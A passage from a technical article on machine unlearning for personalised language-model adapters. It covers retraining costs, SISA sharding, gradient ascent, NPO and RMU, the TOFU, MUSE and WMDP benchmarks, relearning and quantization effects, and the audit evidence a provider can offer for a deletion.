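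The method caused a large loss of accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33 percent, Llama fell from 79 to 47 percent and Gemma-2 from 87 to 74. VaultGemma, whose developers applied the method from the start, shows a similar loss. It scored 11 percent on a trivia test, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 scored 40, and its developers compare it to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

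Differential privacy also leaves each user's contribution in the shared model's weights, although it can help a provider argue that nobody could extract a particular user's data from the model, as the EDPB's test for anonymity requires. A provider that can improve its shared model without users' conversations avoids the loss of accuracy and doesn't have to make that argument.

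## Removing part of what a copy has learned

Deleting a user's whole adapter removes too much if they only want the assistant to forget their divorce, and too little if the provider has also trained the shared model on their conversations. Both cases call for unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. Researchers call those data the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

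### The formal goal

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to produce a model: training on everything and then unlearning the forget set, or training on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds if both produce the same distribution of models. The definition uses a distribution because training is partly random, for example in the order the program reads the text. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, so a provider can't check an unlearned adapter by comparing its weights one by one with those of a retrained adapter.

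Exact unlearning meets this definition, usually by retraining in whole or in part. Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights and aims to come close. The formal version of "close" is that for every set *S* of possible weights,

Pr[unlearning gives a result in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[retraining gives a result in *S*] + δ,

and that the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. With ε and δ both at zero, this is exact unlearning. The condition has the same form as differential privacy, but it applies only to one forget set, after a request.

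*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) warns that this condition is hard to verify after the fact. Few unlearning methods come with a proof that they meet it. Nearly all of those that do are for simpler models, such as image classifiers, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). When a company says it has approximately unlearned something from a language model, it usually means that the model passed some tests.

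### Retraining one adapter

For a personal copy, exact unlearning can be as simple as deleting the forget set and training a new adapter on what is left. The cost depends mainly on the number of tokens. The example user's year of text is about 2.4 million tokens, and the five synthetic versions bring the total to 14.4 million. Running a token through the model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the adapter takes about two more. One pass through the data therefore needs

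4 × 8 billion × 14.4 million ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An Nvidia H100 processor running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so it would finish in 19 minutes, at a cost of about $1 if renting the processor is assumed to cost $3 an hour. If 1 percent of the service's million users made such a request every month, the bill would be around $10,000 a month. A provider would struggle to convince a regulator that this cost is disproportionate.

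Recent data take even less computing to remove. If a conversation is ten days old, the provider can load the checkpoint from the night before it and repeat the later nights' training without it, which takes about half a minute of computing. The provider then has to delete every old checkpoint and optimiser state saved since the conversation, because it influenced those too.

Without the stored text, the provider can still go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this loses everything the adapter has learned since then. It can also try to edit the weights, but most editing methods need the forget set, and many need the retain set as well. The user might have to supply the unwanted text again so that the provider can remove what the adapter learned from it.

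Retraining can also bring some of the forgotten material back. The stored conversations include the assistant's replies, and if the copy learned about the divorce in March, its replies in April may reflect it. Any synthetic data the personal copy wrote may reflect it too. The provider can largely prevent this by training only on the user's side of the conversation and using the base model to write the paraphrases. Otherwise, the provider has to search the later text as well as the passages the user chose.

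### Splitting the training data in advance

Retraining is much more expensive for the shared model. The provider can save a version from before any training on conversations and repeat only the later training, but a year's text from a million users comes to 2.4 trillion tokens. Adjusting all the weights takes six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the text would need about 80,000 processor-hours, or $240,000. The provider could afford that occasionally, but not for each erasure request.

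Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Suppose the provider divides its users into 20 groups of 50,000, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the software combines the predictions of all 20 models. When one person asks for erasure, the provider retrains only the model for that person's shard, which costs $12,000, a twentieth of the cost of retraining all 20.

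Slicing reduces this further. The provider divides each shard into, say, ten slices. It trains on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then trains on the first two and saves another, and so on. If the person's data are in the seventh slice, retraining starts from the sixth checkpoint. With *R* slices, the expected cost as a share of retraining the whole shard is

2/3 + 1/(3*R*),

which is 70 percent for ten slices, or $8,400. Even an unlimited number of slices would save only a third, because the later stages train on the most data and nearly every request means repeating them.

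These savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If *K* people in random shards ask at about the same time, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*, where *S* is the number of shards. With 20 shards, requests from 60 people, or 0.006 percent of the service's users, bring that share to 95 percent.

Smaller shards also make weaker models. On ImageNet, a large image classification task, Bourtoule and colleagues retrained 1.36 times faster after 39 requests but lost 19 percentage points of top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's top five answers. Starting from a pretrained model helped a great deal. In one such test, with ten shards and a different set of images, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. Fine-tuning a language model also starts from a pretrained model, so the loss of accuracy might be tolerable, but the extra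 computation needed to run the system is harder to accept. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out that *n* shards require running *n* models on every question.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee of exact erasure holds only if people's requests don't depend on the models the provider has published. Suppose people ask for erasure because a model reproduced their messages. The provider retrains the shards that contained those messages and keeps the other models, which happened not to reproduce anyone's text. A fresh round of training wouldn't select models in that way. Retraining everything with new random choices avoids the problem, and another advantage of giving each person a separate adapter is that this retraining takes little compute.

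*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a variant for adapters that trains different LoRA layers on different slices of the data in sequence. If each month's text had its own layers, erasing October's text would mean switching off the layers for October, November and December. This takes no retraining, but erasing January's text would mean switching off the layers for the whole year.

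Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping data that people are likely to want removed. The example service could train one small adapter on messages about family and health and another on everything else. It could then remove what it had learned about a user's divorce without affecting what it had learned about their work projects, provided the messages were in the right group.

### Editing the weights

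Gradient ascent is the simplest form of approximate unlearning. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to a text, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set. If *p* is the probability of a passage, the training program minimises

average of log *p* over the forget set.

Log *p* has no lower limit, and the push on the weights doesn't fade as *p* approaches zero, so the program continues to change the model long after the passage has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1 percent of its fine-tuning data, the result was best after six steps and then deteriorated drastically, and the model went on to produce gibberish. Stopping in time would help, but they found no pattern that predicts when to stop.

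Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β) over the forget set,

where *p*₀ is the passage's probability before unlearning and β is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Each step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by

2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β),

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. Take an answer of 20 tokens and set β to 0.1. Once the probability of every token has fallen to a tenth, that of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰, and the multiplier is 0.02. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

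Either method works better with a retain loss, which means ordinary training on the retain set at the same time. This preserves the model's other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a moderate amount also improved the forgetting, but too much made it worse again. They suggest that the retain loss keeps the usual form of an answer intact while NPO removes the facts.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's intermediate results instead of its answers. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for a text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) what it computed before unlearning. RMU minimises

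‖*h*(forget text) − *c****u***‖² + α‖*h*(retain text) − *h*₀(retain text)‖²,

where ***u*** is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push and α sets the weight of the second term. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this form and several variants. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forgotten subject comes up. The method comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose early version, CUT, calculated a direction by subtracting the model's response to "You are an expert at" a subject from its response to "You are a novice at" it.

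RMU is imprecise. CUT removed dangerous biology but also much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology. The choice of direction also matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that replacing the random direction with one associated with truthfulness made models score better on a truthfulness test while they unlearned something else. A provider that edits a copy this way therefore has to check behaviour unrelated to the request. The edit can also reveal what was unlearned, for example if the assistant becomes incoherent whenever someone mentions divorce.

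Weight subtraction needs no new loss function. The provider trains the model further on the forget set until it has memorised it, measures how much the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights:

*W*_new = *W* − (*W*_memorised − *W*).

The example service stores nightly checkpoints, so it could subtract the change from the night in question. This would leave that night's influence on later nights' changes, because every update in training depends on all the earlier ones, as Bourtoule and colleagues explain.

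### Methods made for adapters

Many recent methods train an additional adapter that hides knowledge held in the underlying weights. *LUNE* (2025) does this with negative examples and reports that it gives better forgetting and better general performance than adjusting every weight. *ALTER* (2026) separates the tokens to forget from the rest and reports keeping over 90 percent of the model's usefulness, compared with 48 to 84 percent for older methods.

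*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small matrices that at first change nothing, then trains them to disrupt the model's answers about the forget set. It describes the matrices as pluggable, and removing them restores the original computation. This is convenient for a developer who may want to reverse a decision, but it means that the data someone asked to have erased still influences the weights stored on disk. Anyone with the original weights and the matrices can recover that influence by leaving the matrices out.

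A provider of personal copies needs to edit the adapter that learned the data. *MAAT* (2026) tests this by training facts into an adapter and then editing the adapter's weights without merging them into the base model. Both of its test models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, fit on a single consumer graphics card. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers devices that have only the current adapter and the frozen base model, with no training history. A provider whose user refused storage is in a similar position, although the method was built for groups of devices that train together. If the text is available, retraining for a dollar is better than any of these methods, because the provider doesn't have to show that an approximation was good enough.

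### What the benchmarks measure

*K-Bench* (2026) reports that three benchmarks from 2024 still dominate the field: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

TOFU is the benchmark closest to a request to remove what a model has learned about a person. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on the full set, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they divided the average probability the model gave several wrong answers by the probability it gave a paraphrased right answer. They then used a statistical test to compare these ratios with those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The score is the test's p-value, and a value below 0.05 means that the two models are distinguishable and the unlearning has failed.

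All four early methods did badly. With Llama-2, none scored above 0.01 even when forgetting only two authors, and the methods that forgot larger groups well left the model unusable. The damage was greatest to knowledge closely related to the forgotten subject. In one run, answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge hardly changed. By the same logic, removing a divorce would put what the copy knows about the user's children at risk before it affected what the copy knows about the user's job.

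NPO with a retain loss was the first large improvement. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it passed the 0.05 threshold for 20 authors and, after they adjusted the balance between the two losses, for as many as 180. But a p-value above 0.05 shows only that the test detected no difference. With two authors there are only 40 questions, so the test can miss quite large differences.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests removal on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference still reveals that the text was in the training data. It also measures how much other knowledge the model keeps, and what happens with larger forget sets and repeated requests. The table gives some of the results for news articles. The first, second and fourth columns of numbers are scores out of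 100 for overlap with the correct text. The leakage column compares a membership inference attack on the model after removal with the same attack on the retrained model, so zero is ideal and large positive or negative values are bad.

| Model | Recites forget set | Answers questions on forget set | Membership leakage | Answers questions on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
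| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Weight subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

The target is to match the retrained model, which can still guess a third of the answers because some news is predictable. A model that scores zero has therefore had too much removed, and the attack can detect that as well. Gradient ascent came closest to the target on leakage, but only by destroying the model. Weight subtraction did almost nothing. Performance also fell with each of four successive removal requests, which is a serious problem for a service that expects requests every day.

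WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A good method lowers the model's score to 25 percent, the score for guessing. CUT reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, this knowledge comes from the model's general training, whereas TOFU and MUSE test the removal of something that researchers had just added by fine-tuning. WMDP is therefore more relevant to a base model's safety than to a deletion request, and it doesn't compare the result with a retrained model.

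Scores have risen since 2024. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds steps to existing methods and reports that average TOFU scores for forgetting and for retention rose from about 0.75 to 0.90 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. These scores are different measures from the original p-value, so they don't show how many of the methods would now pass the first test. *K-Bench* argues that the standard tests check only one output channel, such as direct answers to questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that methods that look successful in their outputs on all three benchmarks can still leave the information in the model's intermediate results.

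TOFU tests removing everything about a person, so it fits Anna's request better than it fits the divorce case. Maini and colleagues left the task of forgetting only particular facts about someone to future work.

### Removing data, inferences and outputs

Even with a perfect method, someone would still have to decide what to remove. Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" now covers aims that need different techniques. Removal takes specific items out of the training data and eliminates their effect on the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter, and may leave the weights as they were. Neither reliably eliminates what a model can infer from the remaining data. In their example, a developer removes one person's records, but similar people's records are still in the training data. Someone could then describe the person in a prompt and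 get a good guess about their health.

Their case relies partly on the compute needed to retrain large models on many people's data. That argument is weak for a personal adapter, but the distinction between the aims still holds.

Suppose a user wants the assistant to forget a divorce. Retraining without the passages they chose removes those data and meets the formal definition exactly. But the retain set may still include messages about who has the children each weekend. The new adapter can infer a separation from these, just as the retrained model in MUSE could guess answers to questions about news that was not in its training data. The user can ask for those messages to be removed too, but each removal also loses something useful. Bogen and colleagues describe the same dilemma with photographs, where a request could cover pictures of one person alone, family pictures, or every picture with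 that person in the background.

If the user's complaint is that the assistant keeps bringing up the divorce, suppression might be what they want. It also works on inferences. But it isn't erasure, so the provider should ask the user before using it.

Anna's request is different because she objects that the service trained on her biopsy without a legal basis. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when the problem is a lack of consent, so her request calls for removal. The provider should also delete any inference the service has written down, such as a synthetic summary stating that Anna has cancer. An inference that the adapter could make but hasn't made is harder to deal with, because there is no passage to delete. The provider can only remove more of the surrounding messages or suppress the answer.

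Retraining also won't stop the assistant from discussing Anna's health if her friend pastes the old message into a new conversation. Bogen and colleagues cite research that calls this "ununlearning", because the prompt reintroduces the information the provider removed.

If the shared model was also trained on the biopsy data, the provider can't retrain its 8 billion weights for Anna alone. It would have to rely on suppression until it replaces the model with one fully retrained without her data.

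## Checking that a deletion worked

A provider that has retrained or edited an adapter can tell the user that it has removed the information about their divorce, but the chat window looks the same to the user. How much anyone can confirm depends on what the provider lets them examine.

### Who can check what

Users can question their copy of the model, but chat products rarely show the probabilities behind its answers, so users usually can't run membership inference. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes two further levels of access. An authorised auditor with the versions from before and after the deletion can measure how the model's loss on each record changed. An auditor who also has the weights can calculate how training on each record would change them.

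A data protection authority can get the most access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand information and enter premises to reach equipment, so it can examine the training program, logs and backups as well as the model.

To compare the adapter before and after a deletion, the auditor needs the old version, which the provider has a duty to erase. The audit therefore has to happen before the provider deletes that version, and the auditor shouldn't keep a copy. The comparison can also expose what the user deleted. When Gulati and Wunder compared adapters before and after retraining, their two best methods separated deleted records from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. Someone who stole an old backup and the new adapter could use this to identify, with some errors, which messages on a list the user had wanted to remove. If there were 100 retained records for every deleted one, only 37 to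 79 percent of the records they flagged would be deleted ones.

### Asking the model

The user can check the deletion by asking their copy of the model, "When did I get divorced?" They should first switch off any memory feature and start a new conversation, because the memory feature could supply the answer. Even then, a right answer doesn't prove that the deletion failed, since the copy may have worked it out from the remaining messages.

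A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a deletion worked. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods that had done very well at suppressing correct answers to questions about dangerous knowledge. Simply rephrasing a question, or putting five solved examples before it, could raise the model's accuracy more than tenfold. Even an auditor who tries thousands of phrasings could miss one that recovers the deleted information.

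### Comparing the copy with a retrained one

Unlearning aims to match retraining, so an auditor can train a new adapter without the forget set and compare it with the edited one. This makes little sense for a single personal copy, because the new adapter costs about $1 and the provider could use it instead. Gulati and Wunder make the same point, and suggest retraining in a limited number of cases to check whether the test itself works. A provider that edits adapters because some users refused to have their data stored could try its method this way on volunteers whose data it still has.

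Gulati and Wunder's experiment resembles the example service. They trained rank-16 adapters on compressed versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 1,000 research abstracts or book passages, 200 of which formed the forget set. A common test compares the forget set with text the model has never seen, and an AUC near 0.5 counts as a sign of forgetting. They first ran this test on adapters retrained without the 200 records. For abstracts the AUC was 0.47, within their accepted range of 0.45 to 0.55. For books it was 0.12 with Llama and 0.26 with Qwen, so the test would have marked a perfect deletion as a failure.

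The unseen books came from a different population, and the test was probably detecting that difference. When the researchers substituted unused passages from the same pool as the forget set, the Qwen figure rose to 0.52. An auditor of a personal copy should therefore compare the forget set with messages from the same user that the service never trained on, because a stranger's messages would differ in style and subject.

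An edited adapter then had to meet three main conditions in the same training run:

- The AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the forget set had to move at least half as far as retraining moved it, while the loss on the retain set moved by no more than a fifth of that distance.
- Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, could rise by no more than 10 percent on retained text and on new text.

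On the abstracts with Llama, retraining passed in all three runs. No tested setting of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method called SCRUB passed, even with a retain loss. In one series, four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent reached an average AUC near 0.5 but raised perplexity on retained text at least twelvefold, so a test using AUC alone would have accepted a ruined model as a successful deletion. The tests covered only small models and a limited set of configurations, so they don't show that gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB always fail.

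Nightly training complicates the comparison because it can change the loss on the forget set even when nothing has been deleted. A routine update on 200 new records moved that loss by 13 percent of the retraining distance for abstracts and 6 percent for books. The auditor should therefore test an adapter before the next night's training.

### Testing each record separately

Most membership tests apply one rule to every record, although some sentences are much easier to predict than others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a test that sets a separate rule for each record. They train one group of models on the record and then have them unlearn it, and they train another group without it. They fit a bell curve to the record's scores in each group, then check which curve better fits its score from the model under audit.

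The per-record test was first tried on image classifiers. Each of 256 models was trained on a random half of a standard image collection, then separately unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both the per-record test and an ordinary one identified training images with over 78 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. After unlearning with the two best methods, the ordinary test's accuracy fell below 55 percent. The per-record test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so the ordinary test made the unlearning look more successful than it was.

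The language experiment is closer to a deletion request. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 general examples and 300 invented ones, including 100 with private details such as a named person's salary. They then tried to unlearn the invented examples by gradient ascent or by further training on the general ones. The per-record test stayed above 80 percent accuracy for everything except random strings of characters.

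Even the random strings were hardest to detect after only two passes of unlearning. Further passes made them easier to detect again, because removing too much also leaves a trace. Unlearning may also expose the records that are kept. In the image experiment, the attack did better than before on nearly 70 percent of the retained images after gradient ascent was combined with training on the retain set.

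This test requires extra models. The PaLM 2 experiment used ten of each kind to draw the curves. With the same number, the example service would need 20 training runs to check a deletion that it could have carried out exactly with one. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that an auditor should separately measure whether someone can tell that a record was once there and whether the method removed its effect.

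A per-record test can also challenge a formal guarantee. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches, unlearn that half, and guess from the resulting model which batches the half contained. The better the guesses, the larger the ε in the definition of approximate unlearning must be. Methods without a proof often gave lower bounds on ε above 50 or 60. Since *e*^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, a guarantee with such a large ε is worthless. Methods with a proof gave very small lower bounds, which are consistent with their claims but don't confirm them, since a better attack might give larger ones. The experiments used images and Shakespeare's text, so they don't show how a personal adapter would do.

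### Training the copy a little further

An edited model may still hold information that it no longer uses in its answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and testing it on the others. The facts must be independent, so that learning one doesn't help the model guess another. If the model also recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, they were still in its weights.

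The tests mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and sets of facts such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Each test trained the unlearned model on 628 facts and then measured its accuracy on 157 others. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy returned to at least 88 percent of the original model's score after the same extra training. This held for gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers.

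Deletion worked better on fine-tuned knowledge, which is the more relevant case for adapters. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then made it forget them. RMU still failed, but with the other two methods less than 35 percent of the accuracy returned. That may be little more than guessing, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 percent after the same training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. However, this was only one dataset, and when they built a model to hide birthdays it had learned by fine-tuning, further training raised its accuracy on them from 35 to 83 percent.

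The test can't prove removal, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might defeat it. The test is also hard to apply to facts about a divorce, because the lawyer's name, the court date and the new address are all clues to one another. So an auditor would need to give a retrained copy the same extra training and see whether the edited copy recovers more.

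The example service's nightly training resembles this test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that an unlearned model tends to recover forgotten content when it trains on harmless data that don't contain that content, and attributes this to similar syntax. A user's new messages share the syntax of their old ones. Doshi and Stickland also restored almost all of a model's earlier performance by training it on unrelated data. A provider that edits an adapter should therefore test it again after several nights of normal use.

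Newer unlearning methods resist further training better, but not completely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to methods mostly changing the dominant directions in the model's intermediate results, which further training easily restores. Its own method targets the minor directions, and the model then recovers less of what it had forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports more resistance than gradient ascent or NPO, but less than retraining. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in one test of forgetting and retention, against 0.83 for the next best method, but its results worsened after one pass of training on the forget set.

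### Compressing the copy

Providers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each original number to the nearest of them. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how this rounding can undo an edit. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits the available values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero, and an edit that moved a weight from 3 to 8 disappears. At 8 bits the values are about 1.6 apart, so the edit survives.

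Unlearning methods usually make only small changes to a model's weights, to protect its other abilities. With methods that include this protection, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but this rose to 83 percent after the models were compressed to 4 bits. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. The table shows some of the results on the MUSE news articles, as overlap scores out of 100.

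| Model | Recites forget set: original / 4-bit | Answers questions on forget set: original / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 63.9 / 54.4 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 / 25.0 | 28.9 / 50.1 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 / 33.2 | 46.1 / 51.4 |

After compression, the NPO model was almost the same as one that had never unlearned anything. The retrained model had nothing to recover.

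Zhang and colleagues changed all the weights of a model and then compressed it. A personal copy is often a 16-bit adapter on a 4-bit base model instead. Compressing the base doesn't round the adapter, so it doesn't erase an edit made to the adapter. The edit could be lost if the provider also compresses the adapter, or merges it into the base and compresses the result.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested the first case on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with an adapter the same size as the example service's. It used TOFU's invented authors and simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits. Rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8 to 26.2 percent when the model had unlearned them by gradient ascent, and from 0.8 to 15.1 percent when the method also included a retain loss. Accuracy did not recover with either method on an easier set of facts about historical figures.

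Their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is less convincing. In their 8-bit test, every method had zero accuracy on the forget set, including those that had failed to unlearn and scored about 60 percent before rounding. The simulated rounding seems more likely to have damaged the adapter. They also propose a method that survives 4-bit rounding, but its accuracy on retained questions is under 5 percent, compared with about 52 percent for gradient ascent.

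Merging the adapter into the base model before compressing the whole model may be safer. When Khan and Sohel did this, compressing to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not return. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Llama-2 in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Adapters can be trained with larger steps than a full model, so their edits are more likely to be big enough to survive rounding. In one test on the Harry Potter books, the MUSE leakage score at 4 bits, ideally zero, was −5.9 with an adapter and −25.7 with edits to all the weights.

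Other work confirms the original problem and reports progress on it. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised one older method's recitation score on a MUSE forget set from 0 to 71, while the score for the paper's own method stayed below 1. The paper's method did regain 9 points on another measure, but remained below the retrained model. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of deleted material at 4 or 8 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. An auditor should test the files that users will run, at the same precision, because a pass at 16 bits doesn't guarantee a pass after compression.

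### Why weights can't prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a given record was in its training data. This is a more basic obstacle that better tests wouldn't remove.

Each step of training uses the average effect of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average effect, so training with or without a particular record can produce the same weights. In the simplest case, two people have given the provider identical documents and one of them asks for erasure. Training on only the other person's copy could have produced exactly the same weights. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the record could have produced, the provider has already met the definition without doing anything.

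Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the process, so the provider must use a procedure that removes a record's influence and supply evidence that it ran the procedure correctly. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) partly answers their argument by proving a limit on how much alternative data could produce nearly the same training step. The limit shrinks as the required match becomes closer. Such matches may therefore be rare, but a low probability isn't proof about a particular adapter.

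Deeb and Roger's definition of removal leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a message gives the date of Anna's biopsy as 9 May. If the provider has completely removed that fact, a message saying 10 May would have led to the same weights, apart from random variation in training. The auditor has only one set of weights and can't see what the other date would have produced, so they can confirm removal only by examining or repeating the process that produced the weights.

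The earlier tests are still useful, because a copy that recites a deleted message has plainly failed. But passing any number of tests doesn't establish that the provider deleted the record, so an auditor who wants to know that has to look at what the provider did.

### Evidence about the process

A training log is the easiest evidence to produce. The log Thudi and colleagues discuss records intermediate checkpoints, the data used at each step and the training settings. An auditor can repeat some steps and check whether the results match, allowing for small differences between computers. In the example service, the program could record a fingerprint of each passage (a short code calculated from the text) and sign every entry. The signature shows who made the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the entry is true or complete.

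Repeating the whole run takes little compute for one adapter, but the auditor needs the user's remaining messages. The log can also compromise privacy, because someone who suspects what a deleted message contained could calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. The provider should therefore make the fingerprints with a secret key and destroy the key after the audit.

Trusted hardware can show which program ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip issues a signed report identifying the program inside, which an auditor can check remotely. The provider could publish a training program that excludes passages on a deletion list, and attach the chip's report to each new adapter. Some of these environments can run ordinary software unmodified, as *PAL*M* (2026) points out,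 so the provider might not have to rewrite much.

The overhead is modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7 percent for answering questions with an 8-billion-weight model and near zero at 70 billion, though these figures don't cover training. In *EnclaveX* (2026), one complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds. Older equipment is more of a problem. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls full training inside a protected CPU often impractical, and instead has the CPU recheck a random sample of the work done on an ordinary graphics chip.

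Protection also varies by chip. Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell generation protects data in both. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that designers kept overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. The auditor therefore has to trust the chip maker and whoever has access to the building. Attestation also covers only what happened inside the protected area, so it wouldn't reveal a forgotten backup elsewhere.

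Cryptographic proofs require less trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation followed stated rules without seeing its data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning. *ZK-APEX* (2025) covers personalised models, but there the provider, rather than the user, specifies what a copy trained on a client's private data must forget. It reports that proofs take a lot of time and memory, and that proving full retraining is impractical. For a single adapter, an auditor who may see the data can get much the same assurance by repeating the training. A proof would be more valuable to users who don't want an auditor reading their messages.

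A dishonest provider can deceive verification schemes, including some that use cryptography.

Third-party inspection is the only one of these methods that can cover everything a provider stores, since no test of the model can find a leftover transcript. Inspectors can search the storage systems, restore a backup to see whether the provider reapplies deletions, and trace which files came from which data. They can also open test accounts, tell the assistant invented facts and request that those facts be deleted, which avoids exposing a real user. Inspection requires skilled staff and broad access, and its findings apply only to the days of the visit.

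For the example service, a sensible combination is to retrain the adapter, keep a signed log, and let an outside inspector repeat a random sample of deletions. Trusted hardware is more worthwhile if the provider wants to give every user evidence of deletion without showing users' messages to an auditor.

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | What it can establish | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
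| Asking the copy | User | The copy still gives an answer it should have lost | That no other wording would bring the answer out |
| Comparison with a retrained copy | Auditor or regulator with the retained data | An edited copy behaves differently from one that never had the record | That matching copies have the same history |
| Membership inference for each record | Auditor or regulator who can train many copies | Traces of a particular record remain detectable | That a stronger attack would also fail |
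| Further training | Auditor or regulator with the weights | The edit hid knowledge and left it recoverable | That knowledge which doesn't return is gone |
| Compression to 4 bits | Auditor or regulator with the weights | The edit is too small to survive rounding | That the edit removed the knowledge, if it survives |
| Signed training log | Auditor or regulator; users could receive a summary | What the provider recorded, and that nobody altered it later | That the record is true and complete |
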